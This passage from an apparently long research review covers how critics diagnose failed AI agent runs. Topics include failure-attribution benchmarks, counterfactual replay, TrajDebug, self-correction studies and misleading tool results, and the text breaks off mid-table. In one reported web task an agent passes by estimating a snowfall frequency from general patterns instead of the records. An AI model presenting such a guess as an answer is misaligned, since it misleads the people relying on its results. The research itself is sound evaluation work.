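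It is also unclear how much of the advice concerned the particular failure. The critic received the scoring rules and instructions to describe general changes in behavior without referring to details of the attempt. Some of its suggestions may therefore have worked like the fixed templates in the robot experiment. Testing fixed advice or critiques of other failures would help settle the question, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

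Their training results do suggest that a critic has to keep learning as the agent does. A four-billion-parameter model ended with a ScienceWorld score of 68.58 when they stopped training the critic but kept training the agent, compared with 79.14 with no critic and 82.88 with a critic that kept learning.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the critics were given different information. The web critics had only a failed answer, while the successful critics in DecompGym and ECHO had a record of the work and an outside judgement of it. The Terminal-Bench results of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation, since critiques of whole trajectories raised three of the four scores.

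Access to the record does not guarantee a useful critique. The model in the robot experiment read its program and execution log, but its critiques still lowered its success rate. It was much smaller and older than the models in DecompGym, so it may have been unable to find the problem or act on its own advice. None of these experiments compared the same critic with only the answer and with the full trajectory, which would directly measure the value of the extra evidence.

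The experiments also differ in how specific the feedback needed to be. Lifting and stacking cubes takes only a few steps, so one short template can cover much of what a model is likely to get wrong. A long web task has many more possible errors, and advice about one may not help with another. Repeating rules did not improve the robot programs, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 corrected its unproven claim once the feedback connected the rule it had broken to a line in its code. The models and tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that a critique can help without adding a new rule if it shows where the agent broke an existing one.

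A critique can add more to simple retries when the task is hard. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of three reruns will succeed 87.5 percent of the time, so even an excellent critique can add little. If the chance is 2 percent, at least one of three reruns will succeed only about 6 percent of the time. A critique can then help much more, but only if it supplies something the agent was missing or directs the agent to it.

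One of the hard web tasks was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents could not extract the weather records from the pages they visited. With self-reflection and with the critic prompt, they reported that they could not determine the answer, and failed. In the unguided rerun, the agent passed by estimating 30 percent from general weather patterns, still without the records.

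## Can a critic find the mistake that caused the failure?

A critic that reads a failed run usually finds something wrong, but most critics fail to identify the step that caused the failure. One of the best methods of 2026 identifies the exact step in 55 percent of short multi-agent runs and 29 percent of longer ones. Long runs contain many errors that did no lasting harm, and human experts often disagree about which error caused the failure. More accurate diagnoses seem to help agents somewhat on their next attempt, though the evidence comes from a few dozen failures.

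### What makes an error decisive

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition of a decisive error that most later work uses. (Shaokun Zhang led this team, and Guibin Zhang led the one that built AgenTracer-8B.)

Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ ended in failure and 0 if it ended in success. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep every earlier step, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and call the resulting trajectory τ′(i, t). The mistake is decisive if

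Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the one with the smallest t counts as the cause. The AgenTracer paper gives the same definition in words, but its formula has success and failure swapped. Read literally, the formula would pick out steps whose correction turns a success into a failure.

Whether a step counts as the decisive error depends on what happens after it is corrected. Suppose an agent opens the wrong file at step 2 and makes an unrelated mistake at step 8, adding up the wrong column. If it would still add up the wrong column after opening the right file, correcting either step alone leaves the answer wrong, so the run has no decisive error. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the later actions go right, which makes step 2 decisive. The AgenTracer team instead lets the agents continue from the corrected step, so the result depends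 partly on chance.

A "correct" action also needs limits. If a correction could put the whole solution in the first message, every failure would be blamed on step 1. AgenTracer therefore asks for small corrections that repair one step without giving the solution away.

### The first benchmark

Shaokun Zhang's team built Who&When, which became the standard test. It contains 184 failed trajectories on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. Of these, 126 average about nine steps and come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question. The other 58 average about 52 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of five agents.

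Three experts named the responsible agent and step in each run and explained their choice. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to check whether information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The work took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per run. The experts judged each run from its record and did not rerun it with the step corrected, so each label is an informed opinion about what would have happened.

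The researchers tried three ways of using a language model as the critic. It could read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5 percent of cases and the step where the mistake occurred in 14.2 percent. On the hand-crafted team's runs, no method correctly identified the step in more than 8.77 percent of cases.

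Those results are from early 2025. GPT-4.1 was the critic for both Self-Refine and CRITIC in the three-round feedback experiment. Later that year, when it wasn't given the correct answer, it identified the exact step where the mistake occurred in only two of the 58 hand-crafted runs (3.44 percent).

These low scores partly reflect the prompts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, repeated the test with GPT-4o on the hand-crafted runs, this time giving the model the correct answers to the tasks. When they numbered the steps in the log and added a short version of the instructions the human experts had followed, accuracy rose from 6 to 24 percent. A model that has to count through dozens of unnumbered messages may recognise the right error but report the wrong step number.

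### How far to trust the labels

Ma and colleagues also reviewed the labels on 29 GAIA cases and considered 14 of them uncertain, some for more than one reason. Nine of the 14 runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own plan and mistakes. In five, responsibility lay between two agents. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the step the experts had marked.

One run shows why blaming a failure on a single agent can be arbitrary. While the team was trying to find a web page through a calendar, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated and didn't report the problem. Both agents made a mistake, so a label that names only one of them leaves out part of the cause.

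Models did much better on the cases with clear labels. GPT-4o correctly named the step in 44 percent of the clear cases and 24 percent of the uncertain ones, and GPT-5 did so in 53 percent and 7 percent. The comparison may be somewhat circular, because Ma and colleagues began by checking model answers against the labels, and disagreements could have drawn their attention to doubtful cases. Still, GPT-5's overall score would have greatly understated how often it found an error that people agree on.

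A critic can also lose points because it defines the cause differently from the benchmark. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, note that the Who&When benchmark generally marks the first mistake, whereas their method picks the mistake that best explains the failure. With GPT-5.1, that method often chose a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the point where the agent submitted its answer without checking it. The benchmark gives this no credit, just as if the method had blamed an unrelated step.

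Rerunning the agents would settle some of these disputes. Ma and colleagues later tested suspected steps this way, and the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states the same principle.

### Training a critic on tested labels

The AgenTracer team produced training labels with reruns, in a procedure called counterfactual replay. DeepSeek-R1 read each failed trajectory along with its error messages and the correct answer. Starting at the first step, it proposed a small correction, and the agent system continued from there. The first step whose correction led to success became the label.

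The team created more examples by fault injection. It took successful runs, corrupted the action at a random step and let the agents carry on. If a run then failed, the team labelled the corrupted step as the mistake that caused the failure. Together, the two procedures produced over 2,000 labelled failures from six agent systems and six sets of tasks.

Both kinds of label can be wrong by chance. As published, the replay procedure tries each correction once and stops at the first success. If a useless correction has a 10 percent chance of being followed by success anyway, and the real error is at the eleventh step, an earlier step has a 65 percent chance of getting the label (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Fault injection can wrongly blame a harmless change when the run fails by chance. In the web experiment by Luan and colleagues, about half of the repeats of successful runs failed with nothing changed.

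AgenTracer-8B started as the small open model Qwen3-8B. During training, it diagnosed each trajectory eight times and received a reward for each answer:

R = F × (0.5 × r_step + 0.5 × r_agent)

F is 1 if the answer follows the required format and 0 otherwise, and r_agent is 1 if it names the right agent. The reward for the step falls with the distance between the named step t̂ and the labelled step t*:

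r_step = exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2)

An answer that names the right agent and the right step earns 1. If the agent is right, the answer still earns about 0.80 when the step is off by one and 0.50 when it is far off. This partial credit lets the model learn from near misses. The formula doesn't score the written reasoning, even though the agents later received that reasoning as their critique.

The table gives the percentage of Who&When trajectories in which each model named the exact step without seeing the correct answer.

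| Model | Hand-crafted team | Algorithm-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 3.45 | 5.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.44 | 21.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.97 | 38.83 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 20.68 | 37.30 |

Training raised the small model's correct answers on the hand-crafted runs from two to 12. The trained model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, with one more correct answer on those runs and slightly fewer on the others. Guibin Zhang and colleagues describe the test trajectories as new to the model, but it may have seen some of the questions before, since the training and test collections both draw on GAIA. On unseen examples from its own collection, AgenTracer-8B named the correct step in 58 percent of maths failures, 36 percent of general agent tasks and 19 percent of coding failures.

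### Testing critics on injected faults

Researchers can also test critics on faults they inject themselves, so experts don't have to guess the cause. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra did this in *When Failures Propagate* (2026) with an agent that answers questions through a series of searches. They spoiled the result of one search, for example by replacing the documents with irrelevant ones, and let the agent continue. They then tried two ways of finding the fault, a language model acting as judge and a method that repaired one search at a time. Both methods were given the correct answer to the question. On questions that needed three searches, they found between 25 and 48 percent of the faults injected into the second or third search. A random guess among three searches would be right a third of the time.

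A simpler method in the same test found 91 percent of the faults that occurred in the first search and none of those in later searches. It blamed the first search in 96 percent of all failures. Such a critic would score well on a benchmark where most errors come early. The later-search results come from only 36 and 21 failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Bi and colleagues injected faults into successful runs of longer tasks, which gave them 303 failures with known causes. When GPT-5.1 read the whole run at once, it identified the right step in 3.3 percent of them, hardly better than the older GPT-4o at 2.1 percent. Their method, AgentScope, converts each step into a structured record, runs a separate check for each type of failure and then chooses among the problems it finds. It identified the right step in 31.4 percent of the failures with GPT-5.1 and 30.0 percent with GPT-4o.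 The comparison favours AgentScope, because the researchers chose which faults to inject from the same list of failure types that it checks for. The nearly equal scores with the two models suggest that a stronger model alone doesn't make a much better critic.

### Telling lasting errors from repaired ones

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, first counted the errors a critic has to choose from. Three annotators reviewed 50 failed trajectories and recorded an error only if all three found it and cited evidence. They recorded 381 errors, an average of 7.62 per trajectory, and one error in each trajectory was the decisive one.

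The agents later repaired 61.9 percent of the other errors. Another 6.6 percent were not repaired but had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used. The remaining 31.4 percent persisted to the end. Even a critic that ignored every repaired and harmless error would therefore have about three candidates per run for the mistake that caused the failure. These shares are approximate, because annotators agreed only moderately on what was an error and less on what became of it.

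TrajDebug, the method that Qi and colleagues developed, follows each error from its first appearance to the end of the run.

1. A language model rewrites every step at three lengths, of up to 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. When the critic examines a step, it sees that step and its neighbours in detail and distant steps only in outline.
2. It checks each step for a conflict with the task, the earlier history, a tool's output or the step's own content. It has to quote both the mistaken words and the words they contradict, and otherwise drops the charge.
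3. It groups conflicts that concern the same fact or requirement into one error. It then decides whether the agent corrected the error and whether the error left a mark on the outcome. An error stays on the shortlist if it was never corrected and affected the result, or if correcting it took more than half of the run.
4. The model chooses the error on the shortlist that best explains the failure. It can name a step that isn't on the list if it supplies the missing evidence.

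In one 49-step run, a customer wanted to change a flight booking and spend no more than $200 on extras. Upgrading both flights to business class would have cost $408, so at step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152, although the airline's policy required the same cabin on every flight in a booking. When the agent tried to make the change, the system charged for two business-class seats, which the gift card didn't cover. The agent took this for a payment problem, tried other ways to pay and finally passed the customer to a human.

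TrajDebug found 15 conflicts in this run, grouped them into nine errors and kept four. One was a forgotten $30 insurance fee at step 13, and two were payment mistakes after step 30. It identified the fourth, at step 25, as the cause of the failure, as the human annotators had. The payment mistakes are the most visible part of the failure, but the plan would have been invalid with any payment method.

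### TrajDebug's scores

Qi and colleagues compared TrajDebug with seven models that each read the trajectory in a single prompt. The tests included Who&When, AgentDebugBench (an earlier collection), and 486 newly labelled failures from tau2-bench and SWE-Bench Pro (a set of long software tasks). The table shows the percentage of runs in which each critic named the exact step.

| Source of the failures | Average steps | Seven models, lowest to highest | TrajDebug |
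|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-built teams | 9 | 28.6–46.8 | 48.4 |
| GAIA | 29 | 20.4–34.7 | 38.8 |
| tau2-bench | 29 | 41.5–52.5 | 52.8 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted team | 52 | 12.1–27.6 | 22.4 |
| WebShop | 52 | 14.0–32.0 | 26.0 |
| ALFWorld | 60 | 9.0–19.0 | 26.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 120 | 7.0–17.4 | 24.4 |

TrajDebug averaged 34.1 percent over the seven sets. Models given a single prompt averaged from 20.0 percent (GPT-5.4) to 31.3 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with Claude Opus 4.6 at 29.4 percent. Across all runs grouped by length, the competing methods fell from 35–50 percent in the shortest group to below 15 percent in the longest, while TrajDebug stayed above 20 percent.

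The SWE-Bench Pro score might be even lower on all 110 coding failures that the researchers labelled. They dropped 24 because no two of the three annotators chose the same step.

The fairest comparison is with Qwen3-235B, the model TrajDebug uses, which scored 25.7 percent with a single prompt. TrajDebug used about 1.4 million input and output tokens per trajectory, 40 times as many as the single prompt. When Qwen3-235B diagnosed each trajectory 40 times and the most common answer was used, it scored 29.6 percent. About half of TrajDebug's lead over the single prompt therefore remained with roughly equal token use.

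The single-prompt models also worked from shortened records. Qi and colleagues cut each step to 2,048 characters and the whole trajectory to 16,384 tokens, which is little for a 120-step coding run. Allowing more characters per step did not raise accuracy, but they report no test with a higher overall limit. Gemini or Claude might match TrajDebug if they could read the whole trajectory.

Removing parts of TrajDebug had the following effect on the average for tau2-bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

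| Version | Exact step (percent) |
|---|---|
| Full TrajDebug | 38.6 |
| Without the requirement for quoted evidence | 33.6 |
| Without tracking whether errors were repaired | 31.3 |
| Without the three-length compression | 17.6 |
| Single prompt, none of these parts | 30.1 |

Without compression, the system cut the record as crudely as the single-prompt models did, and it performed far worse than a single prompt. Several rounds of analysis apparently make the results worse if each round works from an incomplete record.

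The shortlist seems less important than the design suggests. It contained the annotated step in only 42 percent of the 869 runs. TrajDebug named 363 steps correctly, and 197 of those were not on its shortlist. The earlier stages may still have helped by making the model examine the run closely.

A critic may find the mistake more often when it is told how the run failed. To help the annotators, the researchers had three models suggest labels from the full trajectory and the failing tests or unmet requirements. GPT-5.4's suggestion matched the final human label in 55.8 percent of the coding failures, compared with 10.5 percent when it had only the shortened trajectory. Part of that increase must come from the longer record, and part may come from the annotators seeing the suggestions before they chose.

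### Changing how the critic reads the run

Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, treated the layout of the log as the main problem. One model turns the log into a map. Each point covers one or more steps, and a link shows that a later action reused something from an earlier one. A checking stage looks for links that the log doesn't support. A second model then starts from a suspicious point and follows the links backwards. It attributes the error to an earlier step only if the original log confirms that the error came from there.

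The table shows the percentage of exact steps found in the algorithm-built runs of Who&When, without the correct answer.

| What the critic read | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 46.4 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| Same log, grouped by agent | 48.8 | 48.4 | 45.2 |
| Map, with access to the log | 55.2 | 54.0 | 53.2 |

Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent added no information but more than doubled the scores of the two older models. With the map, all three models scored within about two points of one another. Much of the apparent difference between critics may therefore come from formatting. The AgenTracer team measured 38.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 on the same runs, almost twice the 20.6 percent that Bakish and colleagues got from the original log.

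The map helped most with errors later in a run. For mistakes at step 5 or beyond, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 10.8 to 40.5 percent. With Claude Opus 5, 84 percent of answers were within three steps of the labeled step, but in a nine-step run a random guess would also be that close about 63 percent of the time.

On the longer, hand-crafted runs, the method found 29.3 percent of the steps. A 2025 method that used GPT-4o had already reached the same figure, so more than a year of better models had brought no visible progress on these runs. Uncertain labels may be part of the reason. Giving the critic the correct answer lowered the scores slightly on both sets, so the lack of that answer doesn't seem to be the problem.

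### Good evidence for the wrong cause

A critic can quote the record of a failed run accurately and still misidentify the mistake. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 270 failed runs by agents that work from images, either on a computer screen or in a simulated home. The best critic was GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the record. On scales from 0 to 100 that give partial credit, it scored 75.7 for its evidence but only 39.3 for locating the error and 35.6 for identifying its type.

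In one of these runs, an agent filling in a reimbursement form misread a grade of B as an A at step 26. At step 75, it applied an allowance of 100 percent instead of 80, and at step 83 it entered too high an amount. A critic could correctly point out the wrong allowance or amount without finding the misread grade.

The critics had even more trouble describing how an error spread. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.9 for how well the record supported the links in its explanations, but 15.0 for naming the same events as the annotators. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to grade how well the record supported each diagnosis, which may have inflated its own results. The scores for location come from a formula, so they don't have this problem.

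Zhao and colleagues mention *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which succeeds the original benchmark and covers more varied tasks and kinds of input. Its full title includes the question of whether language models can "really" attribute failures in AI agents.

### Does better localisation lead to better retries?

Finding the decisive error doesn't guarantee a successful retry. An error is decisive if a correct action at that step would have led to success, but a critic that identifies the step may not be able to supply the correct action. A critic that is off by a step or two may also still give the right advice. *HPFA* (2026) cites earlier work on reasoning problems in which models were poor at locating their mistakes but revised more accurately when given the cause.

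To test TrajDebug's diagnoses, Qi and colleagues had an agent using GLM-5.1 retry only the tasks it had failed. With TrajDebug's feedback, its success rate rose by 12.0 points on airline tasks, 11.4 on retail tasks and 9.0 on a sample from SWE-bench. With a general self-reflection on the trajectory, it rose by 6.0, 9.65 and 6.0 points, respectively.

The percentages correspond to 57 failed tasks, and the table converts the gains into the number repaired.

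| Feedback | Airline (11 failures) | Retail (18) | Software (28) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 3 | 11 | 6 | 20 |
| Diagnosis from a single prompt | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| TrajDebug | 6 | 13 | 9 | 28 |
| Standard hint, step from a single prompt | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Standard hint, step from TrajDebug | 5 | 10 | 8 | 23 |

The researchers did not include an unguided rerun, so some of these repairs may be due to luck. Luck should affect all five rows about equally, however, and comparing the last two is a fairly direct test of localisation. In both, the same model wrote a hint in the same format, and only the step it received differed. TrajDebug's step led to six more repairs, which is encouraging, but a difference of six tasks out of 57 could easily be chance. Qi and colleagues also do not report whether the hints worked better when the step was right.

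Another experiment tested whether the lessons helped with other tasks. The agent received all the diagnoses from a third of the tasks while it attempted the rest. TrajDebug's lessons raised success by 4.5 to 6.6 points. Self-reflections lowered it by 1.3 points on retail tasks, and single-prompt diagnoses lowered it by 3.0 points on airline tasks. Each loss amounts to a single task, so these results are weak evidence that the lessons did harm. TrajDebug's gains amount to two, five and three tasks.

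Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of inaccurate critics by giving agents the annotators' diagnosis. Five models resumed each of the 270 failed runs just before the original mistake. They completed 30.9 percent of the tasks when told where the error was and what type it was, and 31.9 percent when also given the evidence and an account of how the error had spread. More than two thirds of the attempts therefore failed even with the annotators' diagnosis.

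Every agent in that comparison received a diagnosis before resuming, so the experiment can't show how much knowing the error helped. The limit of 100 actions may also have stopped some agents from finishing, because half of the original computer runs had taken at least 167 steps. In the *LEAF* experiment, agents that knew the true cause recovered far more often, but fewer other things may have been likely to go wrong in its robot tasks once the agent had fixed that problem.

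An agent can still fail after a correct diagnosis, as two of the failed recoveries show. In one, an agent had to move a plum, and the diagnosis identified choosing a plate as the mistake. The agent then opened the refrigerator, moved the plate again and stopped. In the other, an agent had kept trying to pick up a can in the wrong place. After reading the diagnosis, it went to another table and found the can, but put it in a drawer instead of on the counter.

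## What evidence does a critique need to be trusted?

A critique is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. When the critic is the agent's own model and reads the same messages, it often accepts a mistake for the same reason the agent made it. Test results, program output and corrections from a user are better evidence because they can contradict the agent, although each misses some errors. Models catch mistakes in their own reasoning more often than they did in 2023, but a 2026 study found that they are still worse at judging answers to problems they can't solve than to problems they can.

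### The circularity argument

The case against self-critique has four premises.

1. A critique is informative only if the critic objects to wrong attempts more often than to right ones.
2. To do that, the critic needs information that bears on whether the attempt is right, either from its own knowledge or from what it reads.
3. A model that acts as both agent and critic, with the same context, has the same knowledge and reads the same material both times.
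4. Whatever made a wrong step look right to the agent will therefore tend to make it look right to the critic.

If a critic approves wrong answers almost as often as right ones, its verdict adds little information. Suppose 80 percent of an agent's answers are right, and its critic approves 95 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones. An approved answer is then right 81 percent of the time, barely more than the original 80 percent. Two thirds of the answers the critic objects to are also right, so acting on an objection would usually mean changing a right answer. If the agent instead used a test that passes 95 percent of right answers and only 10 percent of wrong ones, an answer that passed would be right 97 percent of the time, and one that failed would be right 18 percent of the time.

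*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) describes a competition problem that shows how an error can survive critique. The task was to write every repeating decimal with a four-digit block as a fraction in lowest terms, count the different numerators and give the last three digits of the count. Qwen2.5-72B counted only the numerators that share no factor with 9,999, got 6,000 and answered 0. It also answered 0 after three rounds of Self-Refine. When the model instead wrote programs to list all the fractions, two out of three printed the right answer, 392.

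The argument doesn't cover every error. Models sample their words partly at random, so a model can make an error that it would detect on a second reading. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it.

### Self-correction without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside feedback. (ReFlect is by a different Huang.) The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the researchers checked each answer against the correct one and stopped revising once it was right.

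| Percent correct | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| After one round, no labels | 75.1 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| After two rounds, no labels | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| With labels | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| After one round, no labels | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| After two rounds, no labels | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |
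| With labels | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |

Without labels, no score ended higher than it began. Some of the small changes could be chance, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA. GPT-3.5's drop on CommonsenseQA is too large to be chance.

The gains with labels are little evidence of the quality of the reviews. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so using the label to rule one out leaves four. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining options, it would have reached about 88 percent after two rounds, close to the 89.7 percent it scored.

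Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of Self-Refine's best results. ChatGPT had reached 67 percent at writing sentences that include given concepts, but the feedback prompt contained fuller instructions than the prompt for the first draft. With better instructions from the start, the first draft scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. The critique had apparently supplied instructions that the first prompt should have included.

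### The dispute over prompts and randomness

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024; not the DENSE team) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the earlier test had pushed models to change their answers. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass is likely to be in a field. When the next prompt told it to find problems with that answer, it wrote that snakes also live elsewhere and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when a neutral prompt asked it to verify the answer.

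Their other objection concerned temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If α is the model's basic probability of approving an answer and T is the temperature, then

chance of approval = α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

If a model approves an answer 60 percent of the time and objects 40 percent of the time at temperature 1, it will object 31 percent of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it will always approve. Lowering the temperature protects right answers from random objections, but it also makes the model approve a wrong answer every time if it was already more likely to approve than object.

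With neutral prompts and zero temperature, GPT-3.5's score on 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions rose from 75.92 to 76.00 percent after it reviewed its answers, giving its verdict before its reasons. When it gave the reasons first, its score rose to 76.49 percent. Those gains are one and seven answers. When the model gave its first answers without reasoning, a review that began with reasons raised its score from 75.35 to 75.92 percent, the same score it got by reasoning before its first answers.

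These results explain much of the drop in scores in the 2023 test but show almost no improvement from self-correction. Huang and colleagues had also tried a temperature of zero and more neutral wording with two other models. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its maths answers, its score fell from 91.5 to 91.0 percent, a difference of one question. Llama-2's score still fell from 62.0 to 41.5 percent over two rounds.

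### Recovering from a planted error

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that models can correct themselves. A model began to solve a maths problem, and after 100 tokens another model inserted an error into the text. The first model then continued from the altered text as if it had written it all, with no prompt to check its work.

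In one problem, a worker's overtime rate was 1.2 times her usual rate, but the planted text gave it as 1.5 times. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then identified the mismatch with the problem and corrected itself. Planted errors lowered this model's GSM8K score from 96.4 to 43.1 percent. The small Command R7B fell from 88.0 to 10.8 percent, while R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, fell only from 96.4 to 89.3 percent.

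R1's result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning. But a planted error doesn't come from the model's own beliefs, so it doesn't test the circularity argument's claim about shared misunderstandings. In the overtime problem, the question also still contained the right figure. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors may have been easier to spot than natural ones.

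### Conditions under which correction works

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work up to May 2024, concluded that the main difficulty is producing the feedback. Models could generally revise an answer when the feedback was reliable. The survey found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks without outside information, and it listed CRITIC without its tools among the negative results. It identified three situations where correction does work.

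- The answer splits into parts that are easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can ask itself about each birthplace separately.
- A reliable outside source is available, such as a program that runs the code or a search engine.
- Researchers have trained the model to give feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.

Kamoi and colleagues add that, in a fair test, the first answer should be as good as the available resources allow. If a system can search the web, it should search before it first answers. Otherwise, a later correction may only show that searching helps. The same standard applies to agents. In Aphale and Singh's robot experiment, for example, fixed advice worked even better when given before the first attempt.

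### A checklist during the task

The pilot experiment for ReFlect tested whether models would notice errors if they stopped regularly to look for them. Huang ran two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, on ten problems from each of six areas, including competition maths, financial tables, software repair and household plans. Each model tried each problem in three ways: directly, in alternating steps of reasoning and action, and in the same alternating steps with a checklist after every third step. That made 360 runs, 120 of them with the checklist.

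The checklist covered the current state, consistency with earlier steps, unsupported assumptions, direction and what to do next. It did not give the best result in any area for either model. On competition maths, neither model solved any of its ten problems with the checklist, while Qwen solved one and Llama solved two by answering directly. On household plans, the checklist did better than the same steps without it on some measures, but it did not beat direct answers. Each comparison used only ten problems, so the ranking of the methods often depended on a single problem.

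Huang examined 100 of Qwen's checklist entries and classed 90 as boilerplate, with no contradictions listed and a decision to continue. The answer changed after a check in only one of the 120 runs, and both the old and new answers were wrong. The extra text also caused problems for Llama, which got stuck repeating itself in 23 percent of its checklist runs and hit the length limit in 25 percent.

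This is good evidence against asking models of this kind to check their own work at set intervals without new information. We can infer less from it about a separate critic, or about newer models trained to check their reasoning.

Huang later tested nine checking methods on 300 problems and reports that they wrongly accepted answers at rates of 76 to 98 percent. One method used a different model, GPT-4o mini, which saw only the problem and the answer, and its rates were 84 and 90 percent. Huang takes this as proof that shared errors did not cause the wrong approvals. But GPT-4o mini may have been too weak to judge the problems, whether or not it shared the agent's errors. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the rates are shares of all wrong answers or of all approved answers. About four fifths of the answers were wrong, so if the rates are shares of approved answers, a checker that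 approved everything would score about 80 percent. The rates are even harder to interpret because a method that included the correct answers also scored 87 percent.

### Tool results that look right but are wrong

The tools an agent consults can return false information in a normal format. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Reflex* that nothing in the agent's context then contradicts the failed plan, so a critique tends to repeat it. The infant-formula run, whose file came from the wrong period, is an example.

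Dong and colleagues support the argument with results from VitaBench, a set of long tasks involving deliveries, shops and travel. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 11.4 percent by itself, 6.8 percent with Reflexion and 7.3 percent with ExpeL, a method that stores lessons from earlier tasks. Their argument is plausible, but the fall on VitaBench is weak support for it, because Reflexion raised the model's average over five benchmarks from 40.2 to 44.7 percent. Reflexion also helped on a benchmark that deliberately disrupts tool results, raising the score from 3.3 to 7.8 percent on VitaBench tasks and from 14.1 to 17.2 percent on tau2-bench tasks. Those disruptions include missing and redundant information as well as false results, so the scores don't isolate the problem that Dong and colleagues describe.

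Their remedy is to train the agent to recover from tool failures. They collected 24,510 error messages from tools, such as timeouts and refused permissions, and inserted similar failures into practice tasks. A model compared successful and failed attempts and wrote rules for recovery. They then trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which following such a rule had led to success. One rule for a market-data service required the agent to check all returned rows against the company, dates and number of rows it had requested.

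The trained model went off course in 28.5 percent of disrupted runs, compared with 56.1 percent for the original model. Among the tool problems, its advantage was largest on misleading results. A rule like the one for market data can help the agent catch the wrong file in the infant-formula run, because the file's date conflicts with the date in the request. If a tool returned the right date with invented sales figures, the agent would need a second source to check them.

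### Feedback from someone who knows

A user often has information that the model lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured the value of this information for chat answers rather than agent runs. A model inserted errors into good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and wrote the feedback a user might give. Other models then revised the answers with or without this feedback.

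On planted errors, feedback raised the share fixed from 86.3 to 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7 to 77.9 percent for Qwen3-8B. On real conversations, the shares rose from 70 to 89 percent and from 26 to 53 percent, respectively. The results on real conversations are less certain because automatic grading agreed poorly with human judgements there, though it agreed well on the planted errors.

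The researchers also varied how much the feedback revealed. The table gives the percentage of planted errors fixed. (For Qwen3-8B without feedback, it uses the 49.2 percent that the paper gives for this comparison.)

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

About a third of the full gain came from knowing that an error existed. For Qwen3-8B, the largest increase came from being told the solution. The feedback was always accurate because the model that wrote it had planted the error, so these are the gains from a correct critique, not a typical one.

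The study also tested the circularity argument more directly. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of Qwen's answers in which only one had fixed the error. It chose the right one 87.7 percent of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, and 72.2 percent for errors it could fix only with feedback. Some of this gap may reflect problems that are hard for any judge, but it fits the idea that a model's limits as a solver also limit it as a critic. Such a critic is still useful, since even the lower score is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

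### What each kind of evidence can reveal

The table orders sources roughly by how little they depend on the critic's own judgement.

| Source | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
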